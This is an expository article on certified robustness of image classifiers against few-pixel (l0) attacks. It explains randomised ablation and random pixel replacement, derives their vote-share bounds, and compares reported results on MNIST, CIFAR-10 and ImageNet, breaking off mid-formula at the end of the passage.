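# Certified robustness when an attacker can change a few pixels: voting ensembles, their cost and the alternatives

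## The problem: proving that no few-pixel change alters the prediction

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. A network can do very well on ordinary images and still fail on images that someone has altered on purpose. Researchers call an altered image an adversarial example if the change alters the classifier's label but not the label a person would give.

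Much of the work on robustness concerns faint changes spread over the whole image. In a few-pixel attack, or sparse attack, the attacker instead alters only a handful of pixels but may set each of them to any value. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) mentions physical counterparts, such as broken pixels in an LED screen that fool an object detector and stickers on road signs that make a self-driving system fail. A few wrong pixels give people little trouble, but they can mislead a classifier. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) cites a 2019 result by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel badly degraded the performance of many of the best image recognition models of the time.

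### The attacker, the certificate and the scores

Write a grey image with $d$ pixels as a list of values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The $\ell_0$ distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ,

$$\|x - x'\|_0 = |\{i : x_i \neq x'_i\}|.$$

A changed pixel adds one to the distance whether it moves from 0.50 to 0.51 or from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of $r$ may replace $x$ with any image $x'$ in $[0,1]^d$ such that $\|x - x'\|_0 \le r$. These images form the $\ell_0$ ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Pal and colleagues note that restricting values to $[0,1]$ does not meaningfully weaken the attacker, because a classifier can first clip any values outside that range.

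A certificate is a proof, for one image and one classifier, that every image in the ball receives the same label. It holds whichever pixels the attacker changes and however much the attacker knows about the classifier. The certified radius of an image is the largest $r$ for which such a proof succeeds. Certified accuracy at $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least $r$. It is close to ordinary accuracy at $r = 0$ and cannot rise as $r$ grows.

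Papers often summarize the curve by the median certified radius, which is the largest $r$ at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. Misclassified images count as failures at every radius. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, give an example with five images, of which two are misclassified and the other three have certified radii of 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy is 3/5 at $r = 1$ and 2/5 at $r = 2$, so the median certified radius is 1. Equivalently, it is the middle entry of the sorted list $-\infty, -\infty, 1, 2, 3$, where each misclassified image has a radius of $-\infty$. Leaving out the misclassified images would raise the median to 2, so a classifier could score higher by getting its hardest images wrong.

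The rule matters where accuracy is low. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, one of Levine and Feizi's classifiers was right on 61% of the images. Its median certified radius was 16 pixels over all images and 33 over the correctly classified ones. The median is also only one point on the curve. Two settings of their MNIST classifier share a median of 7 pixels, but one labels 94.68% of unaltered images correctly and the other 97.78%.

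### A failed attack is not a proof

If a search program tries a million five-pixel changes to an image and none changes the predicted label, the prediction may be robust, or the program may have missed a change that works. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) motivate certificates by noting that the failure of one search technique does not rule out the success of another.

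Some defences have held up against one attack and then failed against a stronger one. *k*-winners-take-all was a network design whose scores deliberately jumped as the input changed. This was meant to stop attacks from using the gradient, which shows which small changes to the input move the scores fastest. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their stronger version. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack that lowers this accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations. That attack made faint changes over the whole image, but few-pixel attacks also vary in strength. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares sPGD, which follows the gradient, with Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and keeps the swaps that help. On two networks trained to resist sPGD, sPGD left 75 to 84% of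 the images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left only 35 to 61%. On an ImageNet network with a budget of 50 pixels, sPGD was the stronger attack, leaving 30.5% unbroken to Sparse-RS's 40.3%. In each case, testing with only the weaker attack would have made the network look more robust than it was.

Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness and certificates give a lower bound, and the two can be far apart. Levine and Feizi's best MNIST classifier has a median certified radius of 8 pixels. The attack they ran against it needed a median of 31 pixels, on a subset of 275 test images. The smallest change that would change the prediction is somewhere from 9 to 31 pixels.

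*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) defines two strengths of certificate. A deterministic certificate proves that no change of up to $r$ pixels in the image alters the label. (The paper's version also covers tampering with the training data.) A probabilistic certificate holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where the user chooses a small $\alpha$ in advance.

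The chance in the second definition comes from sampling, not from the attacker's luck. A classifier that votes over random views of an image has too many possible views to run them all, so the certifying program draws thousands of them and estimates the vote shares. An unlucky draw can make the winner's lead look larger than it is. Levine and Feizi set $\alpha = 0.05$ and drew 10,000 views per image; Lee and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.001$ and drew 100,000. Since $\alpha$ applies to each image separately, a value of 0.05 allows up to 500 wrong certificates, on average, in a test set of 10,000 images. However, when Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certification with the stricter settings, the median radii did not change.

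### Why few-pixel changes are hard to rule out

The obvious proof is to try everything. Lee and colleagues did so on MNIST images whose pixels they had rounded to pure black or pure white, where changing a pixel can only mean flipping it. A $28 \times 28$ image has 784 one-pixel flips and 306,936 two-pixel flips, and they stopped at two. At five pixels the number of sets is

$$\binom{784}{5} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{12},$$

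the figure that Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, give for the size of the task. This counts only the choice of pixels. With 256 grey levels, each set of five also has about a trillion possible fillings. Trying only black and white at each chosen pixel is no way out, because the scores of a neural network need not reach their extremes at the ends of the range.

Checking every possible change by brute force is also infeasible for faint changes, but there the geometry of the allowed changes helps. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. The usual budgets for faint changes are convex. The $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the largest change at any pixel, and the $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the change. The $\ell_0$ ball is not convex. If an image has two black pixels, $(0, 0)$, and the attacker can change one, then both $(1,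 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are within reach, but the point halfway between them, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is not, because it differs from the original at two pixels. In general, the ball is a union of $\binom{d}{r}$ flat pieces, one for each choice of $r$ pixels, all passing through the original image.

This matters because most methods that scale to real networks push linear bounds through the network layer by layer, and such bounds fit convex sets. One could put a convex set around the ball and prove robustness there. The tightest box will not do. Any single pixel can take any value, so the box is the whole space $[0,1]^d$, and no useful classifier gives every image the same label. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, worked out the smallest convex set that contains the ball. For each pixel, let $\delta_i(y)$ be the fraction of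 the available distance that the pixel has moved, so that it equals 0 when $y_i = x_i$ and 1 when $y_i$ has reached the end of the range on that side. The convex hull is then

$$\left\{ y \in [0,1]^d : \sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i(y) \le r \right\}.$$

When an attacker can change $r = 5$ of an image's $d = 784$ pixels, the convex hull of the possible images includes some in which every pixel's value has moved about 0.6% of the way to black or white. The attacker cannot produce those images, but a proof over the hull must cover them too.

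The size of each change is also a problem. Pal and colleagues observe that setting one pixel to 1 takes an image to the edge of $[0,1]^d$, so arguments that rely on staying close to the original, or well inside the domain, fail. Guarantees for faint changes carry over poorly for the same reason. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate for changes of up to 0.1 at every pixel does not cover a single pixel that jumps from 0 to 1, and an $\ell_\infty$ certificate that covered this jump would have to cover every possible image.

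An $\ell_2$ certificate can be converted into one for pixel changes, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. Changing $r$ pixels by the full range produces a change of Euclidean length $\sqrt{r}$, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $\sqrt{r}$ covers $r$ pixels. Lee and colleagues compared this conversion with a certificate built for pixel counts, again on black-and-white MNIST. At four pixels, certified accuracy was 25.2% by conversion and 52.4% with the purpose-built certificate. At six pixels, the figures were 0% and 20.2%.

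Results are more mixed for resistance that is measured rather than proved. Levine and Feizi quote figures for MNIST in which fooling a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes took a median of 4 pixels, compared with 9 for a plain network. But *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that networks trained against $\ell_2$ changes were among the most resistant to few-pixel attacks on MNIST. Training against one kind of change can therefore raise or lower resistance to another, and it does not provide a proof in either case.

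### Pixels, channels and the test images

A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and papers disagree on whether to count it once or three times. Levine and Feizi count it once however many of its channels change, as do Zhong and Liu and most of the work on certificates. Lee and colleagues count channels separately on ImageNet. An attacker who controls a pixel can change all three of its values, so a certificate for $r$ channel values covers only $\lfloor r/3 \rfloor$ whole pixels, but one for $r$ whole pixels covers any $r$ channel values and often more.

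On ImageNet the median certified radius is 1 for Lee and colleagues and 16 for Levine and Feizi. The real difference in protection is larger than 1 to 16, because the radius of 1 covers a change to only one channel of one pixel. Attack software can also count either individual channel values or whole pixels. Deng and colleagues left one strong attack out of their colour experiments because it counts individual values and their proofs were about pixels.

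The problem disappears for grey images, which have one channel. The two standard datasets for few-pixel certificates are both grey, with $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels per image and ten labels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and its usual test set has 10,000 images. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing, and it is harder. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the MNIST networks labelled between 94 and 100 of 100 images correctly, while the two Fashion-MNIST networks labelled 83 and 86 correctly. Both datasets are easy by current standards. Proofs at five or ten pixels are feasible only because the images are so small, and a radius achieved on them is weak evidence about photographs.

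### Three routes to a certificate

The most common way to certify a prediction is to classify partial views of the image and take a vote. A few changed pixels can affect only some of the votes, so the prediction stays the same if the winning class has a large enough lead. In randomised ablation, for example, each view keeps $k$ randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest.

Another option is to use a classifier simple enough that one can compute how many pixels must change to alter an image's label. Box-NN, proposed by Pal and colleagues, gives an image the label of the nearest axis-aligned box. The $\ell_0$ distance to a box is the number of pixels whose values fall outside the box's intervals.

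Both of these replace the user's original classifier. A verifier leaves an ordinary trained network unchanged and tries to prove that no image in the ball gets a different label. Deng and colleagues regard this as the harder task. They say that hiding pixels gives strong certificates but makes every prediction require much more computation. For an ordinary network, in their account, bounds computed over the whole $\ell_0$ ball at once are too loose when the attacker can change more pixels, so the verifier has to split the ball into many smaller problems.

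## Voting over random subsets of pixels

Randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2019, classifies an image by taking a vote over many random subsets of its pixels. On MNIST, for example, the classifier might see 45 of the 784 pixels for each vote. If an attacker changes eight pixels, about 62% of the subsets include none of them, and the classifier gives the same answer on those subsets as it would for the original image. A label with a large enough majority on the original image can therefore be certified, because it stays ahead even if the attacker controls the votes from the other 38%.

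The method belongs to a family called randomised smoothing, in which a classifier votes over many randomly altered copies of its input. A well-known version adds Gaussian noise (small random shifts that follow a bell curve) to every pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large an $\ell_2$ change this version withstands. Noise can mask faint changes, but a pixel changed from black to white still stands out from moderate noise. Hiding the pixel removes its value, however extreme.

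Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, had already trained and tested networks on images with randomly dropped pixels, but without a proof of robustness. Their results show why a vote over nearly empty images can work. With 90% of the pixel values removed, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on German traffic signs and about 13 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a scattered sample keeps most of what a classifier needs.

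### The partial views

The base classifier $f$, a neural network in Levine and Feizi's experiments, labels images that have most of their pixels missing. The smoothed classifier $g$ collects the labels from $f$ as follows.

1. Choose $k$ of the $d$ pixels at random, with every set of $k$ equally likely.
2. Keep the chosen pixels in place and mark all the others as missing.
3. Run $f$ on this partial view and record the label.
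4. Repeat with new random sets, and return the label with the most votes.

In symbols, let $S$ be the random set of kept pixels and $x_S$ the view that results. The vote share of a label $y$ is the probability that $f$ returns it,

$$p_y(x) = \Pr_S\left[f(x_S) = y\right],$$

and $g(x)$ is the label with the largest share. At $k = 45$ an MNIST image has more than $10^{73}$ views, hence the sampling.

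Levine and Feizi take their sampling procedures from Cohen and colleagues. To certify an image, the program draws a first batch of views to find the leading label, then a new, larger batch to compute a lower bound on that label's share. Using the same batch for both steps would tend to overstate the share of a label that led by chance. To classify an image without certifying it, the program takes a vote and abstains if the top two labels' counts are too close to tell which label leads. Levine and Feizi count an abstention as an error, but abstentions were rare, at 0.45% of MNIST images for $k = 45$.

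The base classifier $f$ needs to be trained on ablated images, because a network trained only on complete images can't be expected to classify views that are 94% empty. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that a network trained only on clean images need not learn to label noisy ones. Levine and Feizi train $f$ with the same $k$ as in the vote, which may not be the best choice. At a drop rate of 90%, Hosseini and colleagues reached 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training at that rate throughout, and 83.0% by varying the rate at random during training.

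The network must also be able to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. It could not do so if the program set hidden pixels to 0, because a view of an MNIST digit would then look like a few white dots on black. Levine and Feizi instead give each grey pixel two numbers. A pixel of brightness $s$ becomes $(s, 1 - s)$, so white is $(1, 0)$, black is $(0, 1)$ and mid-grey is $(0.5, 0.5)$. These pairs always add up to 1, whereas a missing pixel is $(0, 0)$. Colour images get six channels instead of three in the same way.

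The encoding helps only a little. When Levine and Feizi instead filled missing pixels with the average brightness of the training images, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.72% to 96.27% and the median certified radius fell from 8 to 7. On CIFAR-10, the median radius did not change. Their explanation is that the average is a dark grey that few real MNIST pixels have, so the network can still recognise which pixels are missing.

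### How far an attack can move the votes

Let $A$ be the set of pixels the attacker changes, with $|A| \le r$, and let $x'$ be the altered image. The proof compares the vote shares of $x$ and $x'$ by sorting the possible views into two groups.

If $S$ contains no pixel from $A$, then $x_S$ and $x'_S$ are identical, because the two images differ only at pixels that the view hides. The base classifier gives identical inputs the same label, so these views add the same amount to $p_y(x)$ as to $p_y(x')$. They cancel in the difference:

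$$p_y(x') - p_y(x) = \Pr\left[f(x'_S) = y,\; S \cap A \neq \emptyset\right] - \Pr\left[f(x_S) = y,\; S \cap A \neq \emptyset\right].$$

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and $\Pr[S \cap A \neq \emptyset]$, the probability that a view contains at least one attacked pixel. Their difference therefore cannot exceed that probability in either direction. Counting gives its value. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ sets of $k$ pixels, and $\binom{d-|A|}{k}$ of them avoid $A$. The probability is largest when the attacker uses the whole budget, so for every label $y$

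$$\left|p_y(x') - p_y(x)\right| \le \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

$\Delta$ does not depend on the new pixel values, so the bound holds for any values the attacker chooses. It also holds regardless of how $f$ works.

This generality also makes the bound pessimistic. $\Delta$ depends only on how many pixels the attacker changes, so a pixel in an empty corner of a digit image counts as much as one in the middle of a stroke. The bound also covers the worst case, in which every view with an attacked pixel switches from the right label to the same wrong one, even if most of the changes would not affect a real network's predictions.

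### From vote shares to a certified radius

If label $y$ has a share of $p_y(x)$ on the original image, it keeps at least $p_y(x) - \Delta$ after the attack. It is certain to win if this is still more than half the votes:

$$p_y(x) - \Delta > 0.5.$$

The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the inequality holds. In practice, the program replaces $p_y(x)$ with the lower bound from its sample.

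A product makes $\Delta$ easy to compute:

$$1 - \Delta = \prod_{i=0}^{r-1} \frac{d-k-i}{d-i}.$$

When $d = 784$ and $k = 45$, a view hides the first attacked pixel with probability 739/784. If it does, it hides the second with probability 738/783, and so on. For $r = 8$, the product of the eight factors is 0.622, so $\Delta = 0.378$ and the leading label needs 87.8% of the votes.

| Changed pixels $r$ | $\Delta$ at $k = 45$ | Vote share needed |
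|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 55.7% |
| 4 | 0.211 | 71.1% |
| 8 | 0.378 | 87.8% |
| 11 | 0.480 | 98.0% |
| 12 | 0.511 | more than 100% |

With $k = 45$ on MNIST, changing 12 pixels means that more than half of all views contain at least one changed pixel. Even a unanimous vote on the original image then fails to meet this condition, so it can certify no MNIST image beyond 11 pixels. In general, the largest possible radius is below $0.69\,d/k$. This is because the fraction of views without a changed pixel must stay above one half, and that fraction is a product with one factor per changed pixel, each at most $1 - k/d \le e^{-k/d}$.

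The ceiling comes from the proof, not from any weakness in the network. A classifier that outputs "1" for every image is immune to all attacks, yet the vote at $k = 45$ would certify it for only 11 pixels, and more samples would not raise that number. With Gaussian smoothing, by contrast, the certified radius in Cohen and colleagues' formula grows without limit as the leading label's share approaches 100%, and only the finite number of samples caps it.

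#### Comparing the two leading labels

Requiring more than half the votes is stricter than necessary when the other votes are scattered over several labels. An attack can lower the leader's share by at most $\Delta$ and raise a rival's by at most $\Delta$. Label $y$ therefore stays ahead if, for every other label $z$,

$$p_y(x) - \Delta > p_z(x) + \Delta,$$

or, put differently, if its lead over the runner-up is more than $2\Delta$. Suppose that at $k = 20$ the leader has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%. The first condition needs $\Delta < 0.1$ and certifies 4 pixels. The second needs $\Delta < 0.25$ and certifies 11. The ceiling does not move, since a lead cannot exceed 100% and $\Delta$ must still be below one half.

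Levine and Feizi derive both conditions but use the first in their experiments. The second needs bounds on every label's share to hold at once, which makes the estimates less precise when there are many labels. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the second condition, with a rounding step that is negligible for 784 pixels. It also proves that this condition is the best possible without further assumptions about the base classifier.

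Hammoudeh and Lowd later ran both versions on MNIST and found a large difference for small $k$. At $k = 20$, certified accuracy at 4 pixels was 48.1% with the original condition and 76.3% with Jia and colleagues' version. At $k = 100$, the figures were 84.2% and 86.1%. The base classifier is more consistent when it sees more pixels, so fewer votes go to other labels and knowing how they divide helps less. Jia and colleagues' version also raised the best median certified radius over all values of $k$ from 8 to 10.

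### How many pixels to keep

With a larger $k$, the base classifier sees more pixels and makes fewer mistakes, but its views are also more likely to include an attacked pixel. Levine and Feizi tried twenty values from 5 to 100 on MNIST. Accuracy rose throughout, from 32.3% at $k = 5$ to 98.75% at $k = 100$. The median certified radius rose to a peak of 8 pixels at $k = 40$ and $k = 45$, then fell to 4 at $k = 100$. Of those two settings, $k = 45$ was more accurate, at 96.7% against 96.3%.

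The table gives their accuracies and medians for seven of the settings. The last three columns follow from the formula for $\Delta$.

| Kept pixels $k$ | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius | Vote share needed at the median radius | Vote share needed for one pixel more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 | 57.5% | 59.8% |
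| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 | 92.9% | 97.3% |
| 80 | 98.4% | 5 | 6 | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 | 92.1% | 99.5% |

The last two columns show why there is a peak. At least half the test images reach the vote share in the first of these columns and fewer than half reach the share in the second, so the correct label's median vote share lies between the two, apart from a small allowance for sampling. The median is between 57.5% and 59.8% at $k = 20$ and about 30 points higher, between 87.8% and 91.4%, at $k = 45$.

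When the base classifier sees $k$ of an image's $d$ pixels for each vote, the first pixel an attacker changes puts $k/d$ of the votes at risk: 2.6% at $k = 20$, 5.7% at $k = 45$ and 12.8% at $k = 100$. Up to about $k = 45$, showing the classifier more pixels adds correct votes faster than it exposes votes to the attacker. Beyond that, nearly all the votes are already correct, so more pixels only expose more votes.

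At small $k$ the smoothed classifier can be accurate but certify very little. It labels 74.9% of images correctly at $k = 10$, but on a typical image the correct label gets barely half the votes. That label wins because the other votes are split among nine labels, and the first condition does not take this split into account.

The best $k$ also depends on how many pixels the attacker can change. These are the certified accuracies that Hammoudeh and Lowd measured with the original condition, in a separate run whose accuracies on unaltered images differ slightly from Levine and Feizi's:

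| Kept pixels $k$ | 0 pixels | 4 pixels | 8 pixels | 12 pixels | 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.0% | 48.1% | 34.4% | 23.8% | 15.2% |
| 30 | 94.9% | 67.0% | 46.3% | 26.9% | 7.3% |
| 40 | 96.4% | 76.5% | 52.0% | 16.9% | 0% |
| 60 | 97.9% | 84.3% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each curve drops to zero once it passes its ceiling. The setting with the best median, $k = 40$, is about 8 points lower than $k = 60$ at 4 pixels and 10 points lower than $k = 30$ at 12 pixels. From 20 pixels on, none of the ten settings in the full comparison did as well as always answering "1", which is correct for 11.35% of the test images whatever the attacker does. Whoever deploys the classifier has to choose $k$ in advance, and that choice fixes the range of attacks for which the certificate is useful. For text, where the random operation deletes parts of the input,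 *AdaptDel* (2025) loosens this constraint with an adaptable deletion rate, and reports mean certified radii more than 50% larger, on average, than those of two earlier methods.

### An attack on the smoothed classifier

Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier, at $k = 45$, with the Pointwise attack from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). This attack needs only the classifier's predictions. It scatters black and white pixels over the image until the label changes. Then it goes through the altered pixels repeatedly, restoring each one if the label stays wrong, until it can restore no more. Because each query required a vote over 10,000 views, Levine and Feizi used only 275 images. They kept the best of ten runs on each image and counted an abstention as a success for the attacker.

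Levine and Feizi compare the resulting median of 31 pixels with 9 for a plain network and 22 for the best earlier defence, by Schott and colleagues. But a 2018 version of Schott and colleagues' paper gives 36 for that defence, which would put randomised ablation second.

The proof assumes that every view containing a changed pixel switches to a wrong label, which could account for much of the gap between 31 and the certified median of 8. With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of the views contain at least one. If all those views switched, the classifier would fail long before the attacker reached 31, so the base classifier must still label many of them correctly, at least under this attack. That is plausible, since a view of 45 pixels contains fewer than two of the 31 on average.

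The attack may also be weak. It starts from random noise and improves greedily, without using the network's gradients. Levine and Feizi chose it partly because a count of votes has no useful gradient, and adapting a gradient-based attack would have made comparison with other defences harder. They note that its median of 9 pixels on a plain network is close to the mean of 8.5 for a well-known gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner. But an attack that works well on a plain network may not work well against a vote. A stronger attack might lower the 31 considerably, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

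A certificate for 8 pixels makes a wrong answer very unlikely, but it does not ensure that the classifier answers, which matters when abstentions are counted as successes. The proof is about the ideal vote over all possible views, whereas a deployed classifier samples some of them and abstains when the result is close. For Gaussian smoothing, Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker within the certified radius may still be able to bring the two leading labels almost level and so force frequent abstentions. The same holds for ablation, because its first condition guarantees only that the correct label keeps more than half the votes, possibly by a very small margin.

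### Colour photographs

Levine and Feizi's 2019 results on colour images show a steeper trade-off between accuracy and certified radius. CIFAR-10 images have $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pixels. The best median certified radius was 7 pixels, achieved by keeping $k = 50$ or $k = 75$ pixels. Accuracy at $k = 75$ was 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network of the same type. Raising $k$ to 150 increased accuracy to 85.2% but reduced the median radius to 4 pixels.

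Part of the loss came from overfitting. At $k = 75$ the base classifier correctly classified 99.3% of its training views but only 74.1% of the views of test images. This surprised Levine and Feizi, because the network is rarely if ever trained on the same image twice with the same pixels missing. A larger network narrowed the gap by just over one percentage point.

Because the proof treats the base classifier as a black box, the method also works with networks and images that are too large for most verifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still credits randomised smoothing in general with scaling better than verification to larger datasets and models. Levine and Feizi tested their method on 400 ImageNet images. When the classifier kept 1,000 of each image's 50,176 pixels, or 2%, its accuracy was 61% and the median certified robustness was 16 pixels. Keeping 500 pixels gave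 52.8% accuracy and a median of 0, while keeping 2,000 gave 62.5% and a median of 11. An ordinary network of the same type reaches about 76% accuracy.

Among correctly classified images, the median certified radii were 63, 33 and 16 pixels for $k = 500$, 1,000 and 2,000. The first condition allows at most 69, 34 and 17. The ImageNet classifier therefore comes close to the most this proof can certify on at least half the images it labels correctly. At $k = 1{,}000$, a better base classifier would raise the overall median mainly by classifying more images correctly.

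## Random pixel replacement and the limits of any vote-based proof

In work concurrent with ablation, Lee and colleagues built a vote that replaces random pixels with other values instead of blanking them. Each pixel keeps its value with a fixed probability $\kappa$ and otherwise takes one of the other allowed values, chosen uniformly at random. On black-and-white images, each pixel therefore flips with probability $1 - \kappa$. The rest of the vote works as it does for ablation.

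Random pixel replacement certifies fewer pixels than ablation, but the argument behind it applies to any way of randomising an image. The argument gives the largest radius provable from the leading label's vote share alone.

### The worst classifier with the same votes

Suppose label $y$ has a vote share of $p$ on the original image $x$. A proof that treats the base classifier as a black box has to hold for every classifier with that share, including the one that does worst on the attacked image $x'$. Lee and colleagues compute the vote share $y$ would have on $x'$ under this worst classifier. If that share is more than half, $y$ also has more than half the votes on $x'$ under the real classifier.

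A given view can usually arise from either image, but with different probabilities. Its likelihood ratio is its probability under $x$ divided by its probability under $x'$. The worst classifier has to return $y$ on a fraction $p$ of the views of $x$. It minimizes the votes for $y$ at $x'$ by choosing the views with the highest likelihood ratios.

1. Group the views into regions within which the likelihood ratio is constant.
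2. Sort the regions from the highest ratio to the lowest.
3. Give the label $y$ to one region after another until their total probability under $x$ reaches $p$, using only part of the last region if necessary.
4. Add up the probability of the chosen views under $x'$.

No classifier with share $p$ at $x$ can have a smaller share at $x'$. This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another.

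Suppose an image has three black pixels, $\kappa = 0.8$, and the attacker turns the first two pixels white. The third pixel is unchanged, so its probability is the same in both cases and cancels out of the ratio.

| First two pixels of the view | Probability under $x$ | Probability under $x'$ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| One black, one white | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
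| Both white | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

If $p = 0.90$, the worst classifier first returns $y$ on all views in the top row, which account for 0.64 of the probability at $x$ but 0.04 at $x'$. The remaining 0.26 comes from the middle row, where views are equally likely at $x$ and $x'$, so the total at $x'$ is 0.30 and there is no certificate. If $p = 0.97$, the top two rows account for 0.96 at $x$ and 0.36 at $x'$. The last 0.01 comes from the bottom row, where views are 16 times as likely at $x'$, so it adds 0.16. The total of 0.52 is enough to certify two pixels. The threshold for $p$ is 96.9%.

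The same calculation gives thresholds of 87.5% for one pixel, 99.22% for three, 99.28% for four and 99.70% for five. These thresholds apply to black-and-white images of any size, because unchanged pixels always cancel. The threshold barely rises from three pixels to four, and certified accuracy in Lee and colleagues' results on black-and-white MNIST also changes little between them. It was 77.4% at two pixels, 53.9% at three, 52.4% at four and 35.7% at five.

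Unlike ablation, replacement has no built-in limit on how many changed pixels it can certify against. Every view of $x'$ is also a possible view of $x$, so a classifier that is right on every view of $x$ is also right on every view of $x'$. In practice, the number of sampled views sets a limit. With $\kappa = 0.8$ and 100,000 views, even a unanimous vote on a black-and-white image certifies against changes to only nine pixels at Lee and colleagues' confidence level.

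### Why replacement certifies less than ablation

The best median certified radius on MNIST was 4 pixels for replacement and 8 for ablation. The noise was not the only difference between the two experiments, since Lee and colleagues rounded the images to black and white and Levine and Feizi kept the greys. But the gap is also large on colour images. Jia and colleagues compared the methods on 500 CIFAR-10 images, counting changes in whole pixels. With one changed pixel, certified accuracy was 18.8% for replacement and 70.4% for ablation with Levine and Feizi's original estimates. With five, it was 0% and 61.0%. Part of this gap comes from converting Lee and colleagues' certificate from channel values to whole pixels.

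Levine and Feizi's explanation is that the base classifier can identify ablated pixels directly, whereas a replaced pixel looks like any other. With replacement, the classifier has to determine which values are real before it can use them. In their illustration, an MNIST digit is legible when the hidden pixels are a uniform grey but hard to make out when they contain random values.

They put a number on the difference using mutual information, which measures how many bits a view reveals about the original image. Their example has the size of an ImageNet image, with $3 \times 224 \times 224 = 150{,}528$ channel values and 256 levels for each. If replacement keeps each value with probability 0.1, certifying a change to one value takes a vote share of 59.6%. Ablation with the same requirement can keep 14,521 values, or 9.6% of the total. Each kept value reveals 8 bits, so an ablated view reveals

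$$14{,}521 \times 8 = 116{,}168 \text{ bits}.$$

For replacement with $L$ levels, the figure is

$$d\left(\log_2 L + \kappa \log_2 \kappa + (1-\kappa)\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{L-1}\right) \approx 50{,}590 \text{ bits},$$

where $d$ here counts channel values. Ablation thus reveals more than twice as much while keeping slightly fewer values.

The calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, but Levine and Feizi acknowledge that this is untrue of photographs. In a photograph, a random value often stands out from its neighbours, so a network can recognise some of the replaced pixels.

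The result also depends on the number of levels and the size of the attack. On black-and-white images with $\kappa = 0.8$, replacement reveals 0.28 bits per pixel. At the same vote share, ablation can keep 37.5% of the pixels when certifying one pixel, which reveals 0.375 bits per pixel, but only about 16% when certifying four, which reveals less than replacement does. Mutual information is therefore a good explanation for the gap on colour images but a doubtful one for MNIST. Part of the MNIST gap may come from the different images and networks, or from clean but sparse views being easier to learn from than dense, noisy ones.

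### Ablation's bound has no slack

For ablation, the same worst-case argument needs only three regions. Views of $x$ that contain a changed pixel cannot arise from $x'$, so their likelihood ratio is infinite. Views without a changed pixel are equally likely under both images and have a ratio of 1. Views of $x'$ that contain a changed pixel cannot arise from $x$ and have a ratio of 0. In the worst case, $\Delta$ of the classifier's correct votes fall on the views that disappear, and the remaining $p - \Delta$ carry over to $x'$. Levine and Feizi reached the same bound by counting.

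Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, described ablation as giving up tightness for speed. Jia and colleagues later proved that the two-label condition is tight, by constructing a base classifier that makes any stronger claim false. Suppose the condition certifies at most $r$ pixels and the attacker changes $r + 1$. The constructed classifier returns the correct label on every view that contains one of the original values at the attacked pixels, and the runner-up on every view that contains one of the new values. On the views common to both images, it splits its votes so that the vote shares at $x$ match the observed ones. After the attack, the runner-up has at least as many votes as the correct label. A proof that uses only the vote shares cannot exclude this classifier, so it cannot certify $r + 1$ pixels.

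The constructed classifier always makes the same mistake, whether a view contains one changed pixel or ten. No ordinary network behaves this way. The theorem shows only that we cannot use vote shares to tell this classifier from a network that the change would not affect.

Jia and colleagues also certify that a label stays among the $m$ most likely ones, which is useful when a system returns several suggestions. Let $P_t$ be the sum of the $t$ smallest shares among the $m$ strongest rivals. The condition is

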